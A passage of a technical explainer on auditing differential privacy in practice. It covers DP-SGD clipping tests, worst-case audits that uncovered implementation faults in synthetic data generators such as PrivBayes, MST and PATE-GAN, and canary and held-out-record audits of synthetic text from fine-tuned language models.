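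*Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022) proves a bound on privacy loss for simple models that levels off as training continues. The loss function must be smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped), as in logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. On such a loss, each training step pulls two slightly different models closer together and adds fresh noise, so the influence of a record used early in training fades. The bound does not cover neural networks, because their loss functions are not strongly convex.

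Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, audited neural network training against an attacker who sees only the final model. They fixed a canary gradient before training and compared one coordinate of the final model with its starting value. When they included the canary in every step, the audit matched the theoretical epsilon, so hiding the intermediate models added no protection.

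Over *T* steps, the canary shifts its coordinate by *TC*, and the noise adds up to a standard deviation of σ*C*√*T*. Their ratio, √*T*/σ, equals the μ for an attacker who sees every step. In a network with 68 parameters, the other records' gradients interfered with the canary's signal, so the attacker first had to simulate training to find a coordinate those gradients barely affected.

If the canary appears only once every *k* steps, noise from the other steps still accumulates, and this attack's μ falls to 1/√*k* of its full value, or a fifth for *k* = 25. The measured values fell short of the theoretical epsilon in the same way. Whether a better attack exists depends on how later steps respond to the canary. Cebere and colleagues constructed an artificial loss on which every later gradient depends on which side of a threshold the parameter lies, so training preserves the canary's effect.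 With batches that were large relative to the noise, hiding the steps again gave no protection. With small batches it gave some, but the leakage settled at a constant level above zero.

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, went further with a loss that stores the attacker's running calculation in the model's parameters, so the final model leaks exactly as much as all the steps together. This rules out a theorem that, under every loss function, the final model leaks less than all the steps together. According to Cebere and colleagues, the construction implicitly assumes large batches, and neither artificial loss resembles one that a hospital would use.

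On ordinary networks, attacks on the final model have measured a much lower epsilon than the proof allows. In the 2023 experiments, attacks on 2,000 CIFAR-10 models trained at a theoretical epsilon of 8 measured an epsilon of about 1.6, and attacks on models trained on random images and labels measured nothing above zero. A hospital may keep its intermediate models private as a precaution, but it should still report the full theoretical epsilon for a neural generator.

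A simple change to DP-SGD can also make audits measure a low epsilon. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, add a filter that drops outlying records during training. The filter scores each record using only that record and the current, privately trained model, so two tables that differ in one record still differ in one record after filtering, and the theoretical epsilon stays the same. A filter based on batch statistics would not preserve this property. Audits of the filtered training with planted records (canaries) measured an epsilon close to zero, and the filter caused a negligible loss of model accuracy. Modi and colleagues suggest that either the filtered training is more private than its proof shows or the audits miss some leakage. They describe their measure as a score against current attacks, not a guarantee. An outlier filter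 tends to remove mislabelled and unusual canaries, so an audit that relies on them may test very little.

### A test plan for a changed clipping rule

Suppose an engineer at the hospital decides to clip the gradient of each of the generator's four layers separately to length 1, because this trains better. The old code clipped the whole gradient to length 1 and added noise with σ = 1, and the engineer doesn't change the noise. The stated μ for one step, ignoring random sampling, is still 1. But a gradient with length 1 in each of four layers has a total length of √4 = 2, so the true μ is 2.

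The engineer first turns the noise off, runs the clipping code on a few thousand batches, with and without one record, and measures how much the summed gradient changes. The test records should include extreme ones with a huge gradient in every layer. Any change greater than 1 is a bug, and here the change reaches 2. This test takes minutes and would also expose clipping after averaging, batch normalisation, and a threshold calculated from the batch.

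**An audit of changed clipping code should use an attacker who can insert gradients.** This attacker sees every noisy sum and inserts a canary at every step, so random sampling cannot hide a fault in the clipping. The canary must go in before the clipping code runs. The 2023 procedure adds it after clipping, so it would not test the code that changed.

The standard canary would miss the problem because its one non-zero coordinate lies in a single layer, so its clipped length is 1. The engineer should instead plant a canary with a large value, such as 100, in one coordinate of every layer. The new rule clips each of these values to 1, so the canary's total length is 2.

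The engineer should collect about 1,000 scores of each kind. One training run of 1,200 steps is enough, with 200 steps set aside to choose the threshold. At 95% confidence, a true μ of 2 would typically give a measured μ of 1.8, and a true μ of 1 would give about 0.8. A true μ of 1.2 would give a measured μ just above 1, so the audit can detect fairly small errors. The engineer should also run the audit on the old code, which should pass, and on a copy with half the noise, which should fail. The μ conversion is valid only if the size of the noise does not depend on the records.

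The engineer should also test the whole run, because the step audit doesn't test sampling. The engineer can train a small version of the generator 1,000 times with an unusual patient in the training data and 1,000 times without, then attack the final models. This test can show an epsilon of at most 5.6, so it suits small claimed epsilons. If the software shuffles the records instead of sampling them independently, the engineer should either switch to independent sampling or use the attacker with opposite gradients, which may take 10,000 runs or more.

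| Measured μ for one step (stated: 1) | What the engineer can say | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | The code violates its stated guarantee, with 95% confidence. | Fix the code or double the noise, then repeat the audit with fresh runs. |
| 0.8 | This canary revealed no violation, and an error that raised μ to 2 would have shown up. | Keep the stated epsilon and try other canaries. |
| 0.1 | The audit failed to find a canary that should have been visible. | Check whether a filter removed it, or whether the code adds more noise than intended. |

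In the first case, the engineer can't report the measured 1.8 as the model's μ, because it is a lower bound and the true μ is 2. The other two results don't justify claiming a smaller epsilon than the calculated one. They also can't replace a written proof that the new rule limits every possible gradient to the length used to set the noise, since the audit tested only a few gradients.

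## Auditing complete generators with full access and worst-case data

An audit of the clipping code covers only one part of the hospital's program. A complete generator also reads the table, sorts ages and charges into bins, chooses which statistics to measure and decides when to stop training. A fault in any of these steps can break the privacy guarantee. *What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai and colleagues) audits whole programs, giving the attacker more access at each stage and training the programs on increasingly unusual data.

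They chose PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN, which were among the top five entries in NIST's 2018 synthetic data competition. Experts had checked the entrants' code and proofs. The team audited two implementations of each algorithm. For MST and DPWGAN, these were the competition code and a later rewrite from an open-source package (Smartnoise for MST, Synthcity for DPWGAN). For PrivBayes, they were the versions in DataSynthesizer, another open-source package, and in software by the company Hazy. The training data were a US census table with 11 columns and a table of San Francisco fire service calls with 10.

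### Finding a vulnerable record

DP has to protect every possible record, but auditing them all is infeasible. Annamalai and colleagues first pick the 100 records that lie farthest from their neighbours, using the distance method of Meeus and colleagues. They then run a 64-trial membership experiment on each candidate and choose the record with the highest AUC as the target.

An AUC from 64 trials can easily be off by 0.07 by chance, so this procedure finds a vulnerable record but not necessarily the most vulnerable one. A score that is high by luck in these trials cannot inflate the final result, because the audit then trains thousands of new models for the chosen target.

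### Ordinary tables

The first audits used ordinary tables of 1,000 rows and black-box attacks. They covered six implementations, two datasets and theoretical epsilons of 1 and 4, for a total of 24 experiments. The counting-query attack measured an epsilon above the theoretical value in 16 experiments, and the attack based on distance to the closest record did so in seven. In the nine experiments where only the counting-query attack exceeded the theoretical value, its AUC was at least 0.95, while the distance attack did little better than guessing.

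All the violations came from the four implementations outside the competition, and all occurred because the programs read their lists of categories from the private table. For the competition versions of MST and DPWGAN, the measured epsilon was about zero at both settings. Either these tables did not expose the leakage or the attack was too weak to detect it, so the team changed the data first and then the attacker's access.

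### Building a worst-case table

The worst table for one program may be harmless for another, so Annamalai and colleagues tried several designs. Every design kept the categories the same with and without the target, so that the fault the researchers had already found would not hide others. They also fixed the Bayesian network in PrivBayes and the choice of marginals in MST, so the audit tested how these programs add noise but not how they select statistics.

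Each design had one or more of these properties:

- **Few rows.** The target joins only two other records. In a table of 1,000 rows, one record shifts a proportion by 0.1 percentage points, and the randomness of sampling synthetic rows can hide that. In a table of three rows, it can shift a proportion by a third.
- **Few columns.** The table has only three columns. More columns give the attacker more places to look, but the program has to divide its privacy budget among them.
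- **A repeated target.** The target appears once in one table and twice in the other, so the attacker has to tell one copy from two.

(An empty table would be the obvious extreme, but the programs crash on it. A crash that depends on one record is itself a violation.)

At a theoretical epsilon of 4, black-box audits of Hazy's PrivBayes measured an epsilon of 1.38 on a small, narrow table and 2.64 when the target record was repeated. Repetition made almost no difference for DataSynthesizer's version. For both versions of MST and the competition version of DPWGAN, the measured epsilon was still about zero on every design.

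### Attacks that use the fitted model

The next attacker could see the fitted model as well as the synthetic rows. For MST, the model contains noisy counts, and the attacker knows both candidate tables. The attack works like this:

1. Calculate the exact counts for the table that includes the target.
2. Subtract them from the model's noisy counts and add up the differences.
3. Do the same for thousands of shadow models trained with and without the target, and train a classifier on the totals.

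If the target was in the table, the differences are only noise and tend to cancel out. If the target was absent, every count that should include it is too low by one on average. These shortfalls all have the same sign, so they add up.

For PrivBayes, giving the classifier the model's conditional probabilities directly worked better. For DPWGAN, the audit used an existing attack called LOGAN, which checks how confidently the discriminator classifies the target as real. LOGAN gave loose results even on worst-case tables.

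Auditing DPWGAN required an active attacker, who replaced the target's gradient with a canary gradient in the discriminator. Training software often does not expose the noisy gradients, so the attacker compared the discriminator's parameters before and after each step. The measured epsilons were 0.56, 1.29, 2.88 and 8.31 at theoretical epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 10.

The table shows the results at a theoretical epsilon of 4, using the worst-case dataset the team found for each program. It leaves out Synthcity's DPWGAN, which had a fault that removed its randomness.

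| Implementation | Black-box epsilon | Highest measured epsilon | Access for the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes, DataSynthesizer | 4.35 | 4.62 | White-box |
| PrivBayes, Hazy | 2.64 | 3.23 | White-box |
| MST, competition code | 0.00 | 2.06 | White-box |
| MST, Smartnoise | 0.00 | 3.10 | White-box |
| DPWGAN, competition code | 0.00 | 3.02 | Active white-box |

(Annamalai and colleagues give slightly different values in different parts of the paper, such as 3.10 and 3.22 for Smartnoise's MST, so small differences in the table mean little.)

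A hospital that ran only the black-box attack on MST would have detected no leakage, but this would have shown only that the attack could not find the target's trace in the synthetic rows. Annamalai and colleagues suggest that MST's results are looser than those for PrivBayes because MST compresses the set of possible values before fitting. The compression is more aggressive at small epsilons and may destroy some evidence of leakage.

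### The faults behind the violations

Annamalai and colleagues found four kinds of fault, besides the noise error in PrivBayes that doubled its true epsilon:

- **Ranges and categories read from the private data.** Stadler and colleagues had already found this fault in code for PrivBayes and PATE-GAN.
- **Preprocessing without noise.** DataSynthesizer's PrivBayes measured 4.62 at a claimed 4 even when both tables had the same categories. The team suspects other preparation steps but did not isolate the one responsible.
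- **Early stopping.** For claimed epsilons below 0.7, the competition version of DPWGAN uses the exact number of records to decide when its privacy budget has run out. One extra patient can therefore change the number of training steps.
- **Reused random numbers.** Synthcity's DPWGAN used a fixed random seed so that results would be reproducible. The same table then always gives the same output, and an attacker who can run the program on both candidate tables only has to compare.

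The competition's experts had missed the early-stopping fault. With a batch size of one, the black-box attack measured an epsilon of 35.8 against a claimed 0.1, which is close to the highest value that 2,000 test models can show. The white-box and active attacks missed the fault despite their greater access, because they examined only the discriminator, while the extra steps mainly affected the generator.

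Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues studied the first fault separately in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy* (2025). They trained PrivBayes and MST at an epsilon of 1 on chemical measurements of 4,898 wines. Their target record had two values far above those of any other wine, such as 440 where the next highest was 366.5. When the program read the ranges from the data, a simple attack based on column statistics was almost always right. When they supplied the ranges in advance or estimated them with DP, in all but one case the attack did no better than guessing.

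The private estimate counts how many values fall between successive powers of two, adds noise to the counts and keeps the outermost bins that pass a threshold. One extreme value will rarely push its bin over the threshold. The attack became effective only when the epsilon for preprocessing reached 1,000. It stayed close to chance at every epsilon on an unusual target whose values lay inside the range of the other records. The attack therefore seems to detect little besides the range fault, and passing it is weak evidence that the generator adds enough noise.

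Annamalai and colleagues reported their findings to the developers in February 2024. By May, Hazy's software displayed a warning when it learned categories from the data, while the latest version of Synthcity still had both of its faults.

### Tight audits of MST and AIM at a small epsilon

Earlier audits of MST at an epsilon of 1 measured an epsilon of zero unless the program had a bug. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych, 2026) closed most of this gap. It restricted both algorithms to single-column counts, which makes them identical, and turned off MST's compression of values. One table held ten identical rows of three zeros, and the other added a row of three ones. For each table, 5,000 models were trained at an epsilon of 1 and a δ of 0.01, and the attacker received the noisy counts and 50 synthetic rows from each model. The audit measured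 a μ of about 0.43, compared with the 0.45 implied by the programs' own accounting.

The trade-off curve matters here because, at a small epsilon, the outputs with and without the target overlap almost completely. At a μ of 0.45, the best attack has a TPR of 59% at an FPR of 41%, which the general formula converts to an epsilon of only 0.34. The actual epsilon of about 0.8 appears in the tail, where 2,000 test runs per table give only about 45 false positives and 120 true positives, and the confidence limits reduce the result to about 0.3.

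The μ conversion avoids both problems because it does not need the rare outputs in the tail. Plotting the attack's whole curve also tests the Gaussian assumption, because a mechanism that did not fit it would produce a curve that departs from the predicted one. Here the attack's curve nearly matched the prediction.

The curve also shows which theoretical value the audit should aim for. Converting the claimed ε and δ directly gives a μ of about 0.53, but MST and AIM convert them through an intermediate privacy measure. This is more cautious, so they add more noise than the claim requires. An auditor who compared 0.43 with 0.53 might wrongly attribute the difference to the attack.

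Ganev and colleagues attribute the earlier lower bounds of zero to the choice of threshold. Some auditors chose the threshold with the highest estimated μ on the validation runs, which can be an extreme threshold with a very high FPR. The lower bound then falls to zero on the test runs. Choosing the threshold with the largest gap between TPR and FPR was more stable.

The value of 0.43 is close to 0.45 partly because the audit used a Bayesian bound. With the same number of test runs, Clopper-Pearson limits would give a μ of only about 0.34, even for the best possible attack.

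The team also tried joint counts of two and three columns, with the choice of columns still fixed. For three columns, μ was about 0.44. For two columns, an attacker with only the synthetic rows reached 0.43. MST can therefore leak to a black-box attacker, although the 2024 audit found no such leakage. The new test was easy for a black-box attacker, though, because a table of three yes-or-no columns has only eight possible rows. Neither audit tested the separate private step in which MST and AIM choose their marginals.

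### Six versions of PATE-GAN

PATE-GAN's privacy guarantee depends on dividing the records among its teachers so that one patient can change only one teacher's vote. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) examined six public implementations, including three by some of PATE-GAN's inventors, and found that all six leaked more than their claimed privacy guarantees allow.

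The team trained each version at an epsilon of 1 and used only black-box attacks. One audit used a worst-case table, with four rows of zeros and a target row of ones. The other used the medical records of 858 patients, with a real patient as the target. The measured epsilon was well above 1 for every implementation in both audits, although the method could not measure values above about 4.7.

They then read the code and found 19 privacy violations and five other bugs. The table lists the violations.

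| Implementation | Privacy violations |
|---|---|
| Original (2019) | Has no teachers and no privacy accounting, uses the wrong kind of noise at the wrong scale, and reads ranges and exact label counts from the data |
| Updated (2021) | Gives every teacher the same slice of data, adds too little noise and reads ranges from the data |
| Synthcity | Lets every teacher see all the data, understates epsilon and reads ranges from the data |
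| Alan Turing Institute | Has no teachers and no privacy accounting, and uses the wrong kind of noise at the wrong scale |
| Borealis AI | Omits a logarithm in the privacy accounting and reads ranges from the data |
| Smartnoise | Omits a logarithm in the privacy accounting |

Some of these errors were a single wrong character. The 2019 code uses `^` for a power, but in Python `^` means bitwise XOR, so the noise is too small.

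The label counts explain much of the published accuracy. The original code requires the user to supply the exact number of training records with each label, but the privacy accounting leaves these counts out. On a table of credit card payments, 0.17% of which were fraudulent, classifiers trained on the code's synthetic data scored an AUC of 0.50 without the counts and 0.876 with them, compared with 0.874 in the original paper. Without the counts, none of the six implementations matched the published results on average over four datasets.

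The leakage from the Borealis and Smartnoise versions is harder to explain. The missing logarithm makes them overstate epsilon, so they should stop training too early and leak less than they claim. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie in the algorithm's privacy analysis, which differs from PATE's and, for example, omits a condition in one of PATE's theorems. If so, even a correct implementation of the published algorithm would leak more than it claims.

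Given these results, faulty code may have caused some of the leakage in the benchmark by Ward and colleagues, in which attacks identified up to 19% of PATE-GAN's training records at an epsilon of 1. The developers of the six implementations received reports of the faults in June 2024, and none had fixed them by February 2025.

### Checking the code one step at a time

An audit of a whole generator can show that something is wrong without showing where. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster check for auditors who have the source code. The auditor runs the program on one table and records the output of every step that adds noise, then runs it on a neighbouring table and substitutes the recorded outputs for the new ones. Any step that should depend only on the noisy outputs must now behave exactly as before. If it doesn't, private data have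 reached it by another route. The auditor also checks that the input to each noisy step changes between the two runs by no more than the limit used to set the noise.

This method revealed 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries, with testing stopped at the first bug in each implementation. In Synthcity's PrivBayes, the program adds noise when choosing a pair of columns, but then uses the chosen pair's exact score to decide what to do next. One setting also reduces the noise to zero. Checks of several versions of MST and AIM found no faults.

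Audit results depend on the settings the auditor tries, as one library shows. In *dpmm*, Mahiou, Dizche and colleagues (2025) built versions of PrivBayes, MST and AIM to avoid known faults, including a floating-point fault. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding noise to 100 and to 101 can produce slightly different sets of possible results, and the exact digits of an output can reveal the input. Mahiou and colleagues' audits found this fault in libraries that used the standard NumPy noise generator, while dpmm passed. But they had supplied the data ranges in advance. Cebere and colleagues later found that dpmm's PrivBayes and AIM read the ranges from the private data if the user supplies none.

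### Who would release worst-case data?

Ward and colleagues' case for testing against realistic attackers is even stronger here than it was for shadow modelling, because no hospital will publish a model trained on ten rows of zeros, and outsiders cannot insert gradients while a hospital's model is being trained.

There is evidence that real data leak less than worst-case data. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, audited Private Evolution, in which a server proposes synthetic texts and each user votes for those closest to their own. The server sees only noisy vote totals and uses them to choose which texts to keep. At a theoretical epsilon of 1.695, the strongest attack on people with real reviews or tweets gave measured epsilons of 0.56 and 0.68. For artificial users whose records were random strings, the measured epsilon was about 1.1. A worst-case audit can therefore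 overstate what an attacker would learn about a typical user.

Auditing on worst-case data is the right way to test a DP claim, because the claim covers every possible table. A single table on which the program exceeds its epsilon disproves the claim, however odd that table is. A hospital may also reuse the software on next year's patients, and it cannot know how unusual they will be.

Weak signals also hide faults. If an attack measures zero leakage for a correct version of MST at an epsilon of 4, it may well also measure zero for a version with half the noise, so passing the test is almost no evidence that the code is correct. Annamalai and colleagues caught the PrivBayes noise error only because their white-box audit was nearly tight.

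Many of the faults could be detected without worst-case data. Generators that read their categories from the private data gave black-box attackers an AUC of at least 0.95 on ordinary tables, and all six versions of PATE-GAN failed on real medical records. The objection that worst-case audits test unrealistic conditions is strongest for the early-stopping fault, which the team found only at small claimed epsilons with a batch size of one. Few developers would train a generator for release that way, but any who did would give their patients a false privacy guarantee.

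## Planted and held-out records in audits of synthetic text

An attacker looking for a patient in a synthetic table can count the rows that share her age and diagnosis. Text has no columns, so it is less clear where evidence of her record would appear. If a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its discharge letters and publishes 100,000 generated ones, one of them might mention a retired beekeeper with malaria. The phrase may come from a real letter, or the model may have combined common words by chance.

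To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs a control group of letters that could have been in the training data but were not. The auditor can write canaries and plant a random half of them, or hold back a random half of the real letters. Researchers have tried both methods on generated text.

### Canaries with a natural opening

A canary works in an audit of synthetic text only if the model memorises it and it changes what the model writes in response to an ordinary prompt. Strange text is easier to memorise but rarely changes the response to an ordinary prompt.

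Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) studied this conflict in *The Canary's Echo*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on film review excerpts (SST-2), news articles (AG News) or sentence pairs (SNLI), then generated as many synthetic records as there were real ones. For each model, they wrote 1,000 canaries and flipped a coin to decide whether each canary would go into the training data. They included each chosen canary 12 times, since repetition makes the trace easier to find.

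Their strongest attack uses only pairs of neighbouring words, called bigrams:

1. Count how often each word pair occurs in the synthetic text.
2. From these counts, estimate the probability of each word in the canary given the word before it, and multiply the probabilities together.
3. Do the same with text from four reference models. Each trains on the same private data, and each canary is in two of the four.
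4. Divide the canary's probability under the released text by its average probability under the reference texts. A high ratio means "member".

The estimate in the second step is

$$P(w_j\mid w_{j-1})=\frac{C(w_{j-1},w_j)+1}{C(w_{j-1})+V},$$

where *C* counts occurrences in the synthetic text and *V* is the number of different words. The added 1 stops a single unseen pair from making the whole product zero. The attacker needs the private data, the training settings and the prompt to build the reference models, so this attack suits an auditor inside the hospital better than an outsider.

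The table gives the AUC for two kinds of canary. Natural canaries are real records that the team kept out of the ordinary training data. Unlikely canaries are texts that Mistral-7B wrote with a perplexity of 250, meaning each word is on average as hard to predict as a pick from 250 equally likely words. The last column is for an attacker who can query the fine-tuned model itself.

| Training text | Bigram attack, natural canaries | Bigram attack, unlikely canaries | Attack on the model, unlikely canaries |
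|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.741 | 0.620 | 0.999 |
| AG News | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.996 |
| SNLI | 0.718 | 0.534 | 0.998 |

The highest AUC on synthetic text was 0.77, on SNLI, for canaries that had their own special label. In that test, the synthetic data included records that the model generated for that label, which a hospital would be unlikely to publish.

When the team made the canaries even stranger, the attack on the model kept improving. The bigram attack improved at first and then fell towards 0.5, because a model can memorise a string of random words and still never produce it when the prompt asks for a film review. Ponomareva and colleagues advise that the strongest signal often comes from canaries far outside the distribution of the training data. That is good advice for auditing a model, but an auditor who followed it for synthetic text could plant canaries that leave almost no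 trace and conclude that the text is safe.

Meeus and colleagues build a canary by taking the first words of a real record and having the pretrained model write an unlikely ending, at a temperature that gives the whole canary a chosen perplexity. Many generated records start in a similar way, so the model is more likely to go on to produce text like the rest of the canary. On SST-2, with 50-word canaries at a perplexity of 31, each repeated 16 times, the AUC rose from 0.673 with no real opening to 0.760 with a 30-word one. On AG News it rose from 0.692 to 0.716 with a 20-word opening.

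The evidence for this design is modest. A 10-word opening lowered the AUC on AG News to 0.646. Wholly natural canaries reached an AUC of 0.741 on SST-2. With about 500 members and 500 non-members, each of these AUCs has a standard error of about 0.015, so the mixed design's lead over the natural canaries could be due to chance. At an FPR of 1%, the mixed canaries were not the best on either dataset.

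### Traces too faint to read

Meeus and colleagues counted how many of a canary's word pairs appeared in about 685,000 words of synthetic reviews. The average was 29.6 when the canary was in the training data and 28.0 when it was not. Eight-word runs from a canary almost never appeared in either case. The attack therefore detects small changes in how often words occur together, which a person reading the text would miss.

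One of the clearest cases was a canary that contained the website text "Embed from Getty Images" twice. The audited model's synthetic text contained a 52-character match with this 296-character canary. The phrase did not appear in the reference models' text, although two of them had trained on the same canary. Whether a trace of a canary reaches the published text depends partly on chance in training and sampling, so the audit results for one release may not hold for the next.

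### An attack model trained on the synthetic text

Counting word pairs captures only part of a canary's influence. A planted letter about a beekeeper might make the model slightly more likely to mention honey or stings, without reproducing any word pair from the canary. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, a Google team collects such shifts by fine-tuning a second language model, the attack model, on the synthetic text. The score of a canary *c* is

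$$s(c)=\log\Pr(c\mid\theta_{\text{atk}})-\log\Pr(c\mid\theta_{\text{pt}}),$$

where θ_atk is the attack model and θ_pt is the pretrained model it started from. The second term corrects for text that any language model would find easy to predict. To audit the generator itself, the team uses the same score with the generator in place of the attack model, so the two audits are directly comparable.

The team also has a language model write canaries. The prompt asks for a realistic internal email from a large American energy company around 2000, with details that make it likely to be unique. Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely words more common. One canary sampled at temperature 0.8 is a coherent message about a delayed propane delivery, while another sampled at 2 starts sensibly and then breaks into fragments in several alphabets. These canaries contain no private text, so staff can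 read them freely and plant them many times. But canaries with a natural opening use real records, which then need privacy protection too.

In the main experiment, the team fine-tuned Gemma3 12B, an open Google model, on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which a US federal investigation had made public. The team used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. For each type of canary, it planted 3,000 in the training data and held out 3,000 as controls. Each planted canary appeared ten times, so together they made up 6.4% of the training data. The team then generated 100,000 emails and trained the attack model on them for five epochs.

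One line of the paper's pseudocode contradicts this description by also passing the planted canaries to the attack model's training, but it is probably a mistake. Training on the canaries would make the audit circular, since the attack model would learn them directly instead of through the emails. The main text and the appendix both describe training on the generated emails alone. The results support them, because canaries planted three times gave a μ of at most 0.7, far too low for a model trained directly on them for five epochs.

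The table compares the attack model with a bigram attack on the same emails, for ten copies of each canary.

| Canary | μ, bigram attack | μ, attack model | TPR at 1% FPR, bigram attack | TPR at 1% FPR, attack model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.20 | 0.61 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Real emails | 0.23 | 1.45 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Real opening, unlikely ending | 0.27 | 2.04 | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Language model, temperature 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 1.2% | 17.2% |
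| Language model, temperature 2 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Language model, temperature 3 | 0.18 | 2.52 | 1.5% | 24.3% |

The attack model is clearly better, but the comparison puts the bigram attack at a disadvantage. Meeus and colleagues divided each canary's probability by its average under reference models. The bigram attack here doesn't use reference models or otherwise correct for how common a canary's words are. The Google team acknowledges that using reference models should strengthen both attacks but would require more computation and be less realistic.

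The reported values of μ are also too high for most thresholds, because each is the maximum over all thresholds that leave at least 30 canaries on each side. By a rough calculation, an attack with no signal would usually score between 0.1 and 0.3 under that rule, so most of the bigram figures could be noise. For the canaries written at temperature 2, the reported μ is 2.50, but the TPR of 32.7% at a 1% FPR corresponds to a μ of about 1.9. The TPR at a 1% FPR is a better guide to the risk than the maximum μ.

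The strong results also depend on repetition. With three copies instead of ten, the attack model's μ was between 0.26 and 0.70, and its TPR at a 1% FPR was at most 2.8%. Under μ-GDP, the μ for ten copies of a record can be up to ten times the μ for one, so a measured μ of 2.5 for ten copies disproves only a claimed μ below 0.25 per record. Planting ten copies fairly measures the risk for a secret that ten letters share, such as the name of an outbreak's source, but overstates the risk for a fact that appears once.

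The best temperature for generating canaries depends on how the hospital trains its model. In audits of the smaller Gemma3 1B, canaries generated near temperature 1 worked best when LoRA had very few parameters to train, because a model with little capacity to learn cannot memorise the near-random text generated at higher temperatures. Temperature 2 worked best when LoRA had sixteen times as many parameters.

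### Completing a canary from its first words

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* also tests reconstruction. The attacker has the first 50 tokens of a canary (a token is a word or part of a word) and asks the model for the next ten, taking the most probable token each time. The attempt succeeds if at most *d* single-token changes would turn the answer into the true ending, with *d* between 0 and 5.

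A model can guess some endings, such as that of "please let me know if you have any", without having trained on the email. The team therefore reports the lift, which is the number of planted canaries that the attack completes minus the number of control canaries it completes. If an attack completed 400 of the 3,000 planted canaries and 30 of the 3,000 controls, the lift would be 370. The control count is a baseline like κ in a reconstruction bound, but the team measures it rather than assuming it.

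The attack also produced a significant lift when the team prompted the attack model, which had trained only on the synthetic emails. Canaries generated at temperature 0.8 gave the largest lift, whereas membership inference worked best at temperature 2 and above. A near-random ending is easy to recognise but hard to produce, because each of its ten tokens has to be the model's most likely next token.

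An attacker with the start of a real letter could therefore sometimes recover the rest from published text alone, but would need the exact opening. The experiment also planted each canary ten times, and the paper shows the size of the lift only in plots.

### The gap between a model and its text

Synthetic text cannot leak more than the model that generated it, because generating text is post-processing of the model. The two canary studies measured how much less the text leaks than the model.

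Meeus and colleagues varied how many times they planted each canary in the film reviews. The attack on the synthetic text needed 16 copies of a canary to do as well as the attack on the model did with two, and at low FPRs those 16 copies only matched the attack on the model with one. In the Enron experiment, the audit of the model identified the highest-temperature canaries perfectly, which puts μ at 7.17, the maximum possible with 3,000 canaries per group. The audit of the synthetic emails gave a μ of about 2.5 for the same kind of canary.

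Both gaps were measured at particular amounts of synthetic text. Meeus and colleagues found that the bigram attack improved as they released more synthetic records, up to eight times the number of real ones, while attacks that looked for the most similar records hardly improved. The Google team generated 100,000 emails in every experiment, so its results do not show how fast the gap would close if the hospital published a million.

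Attacks on the model and attacks on the text also detect partly different canaries. Meeus and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.2 between a canary's scores in the two attacks, and some canaries that were hard to detect in the model were easy to detect in the text. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the patients most exposed in the model are also the most exposed in the published letters.

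### Holding back real records

*Phantoms and Disclosures* audits the exposure of real records, with no canaries and no extra models. The audit works like this:

1. Flip a coin for each real record to decide whether it goes into the training data or a held-out set.
2. Train the generator on the training half and generate the synthetic text.
3. List the rare details in all the real records. The strictest version keeps only details that occur in exactly one record, such as a phone number or a verbatim string of text.
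4. Find the rare details that also occur in the synthetic text, and count how many belong to training records and how many to held-out records.

A match with a training record is a true disclosure, while a match with a held-out record is a phantom disclosure, because the generator never trained on the held-out record and must have produced the detail by coincidence.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model without DP on Finance, a dataset of about 56,000 invented financial documents containing invented personal details. The model's synthetic text contained 763 rare personal details, 492 from training documents and 271 from held-out ones. The training and held-out sets are about the same size, so roughly 271 of the 492 training matches are probably coincidences too, which leaves an estimated 220 leaks. An auditor without a held-out set would have reported all 492 as leaks,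 more than twice that estimate.

The researchers still recommend telling decision-makers about phantoms. If a published letter happens to contain a real person's phone number, strangers may call that person, and the hospital will struggle to convince the public that no record leaked.

### From matches to an epsilon

If the training data had no effect on the text, each matching record would be equally likely to come from either half. Under ε-DP with an even split, a matching record comes from the training half with probability at most *e*^ε/(1 + *e*^ε), the same limit as for a guess in a one-run audit. A larger share of training matches is therefore evidence of a larger ε. Let *T* be the number of training matches, *m* the number of all matches and *d_i* the number of matches that belong to record *i*. The bound at significance level α is

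$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{A}{1-A},\qquad A=\frac{T}{m}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}{m}.$$

If *A* is below one half, the lower bound on ε is zero. For the personal details in Finance, *T*/*m* is 64.5%. Subtracting the second term, which is 5.5 percentage points at the 5% level, gives an *A* of 59%, so ε is at least 0.36.

The second term grows when a few records account for most of the matches. All the details in one record enter the training data on the same coin flip, so twenty matches from one bank statement are not twenty independent pieces of evidence. In a test on comments from *The New York Times*, 1,358 of 1,368 verbatim matches came from training records, but the second term was so large that *A* came to only 31%, as if a single comment had supplied more than half the matches. The test did not reject the hypothesis that the text was independent of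 the training data.

A second test avoids this problem by counting people instead of details. It gives each record one score, for example its similarity to the closest synthetic text, and labels the records with high scores as members. The binomial calculation for one-run audits converts the number of correct labels into a lower bound on ε. For the fine-tuned Finance model, this bound was 0.65 from personal details and 3.24 from verbatim strings.

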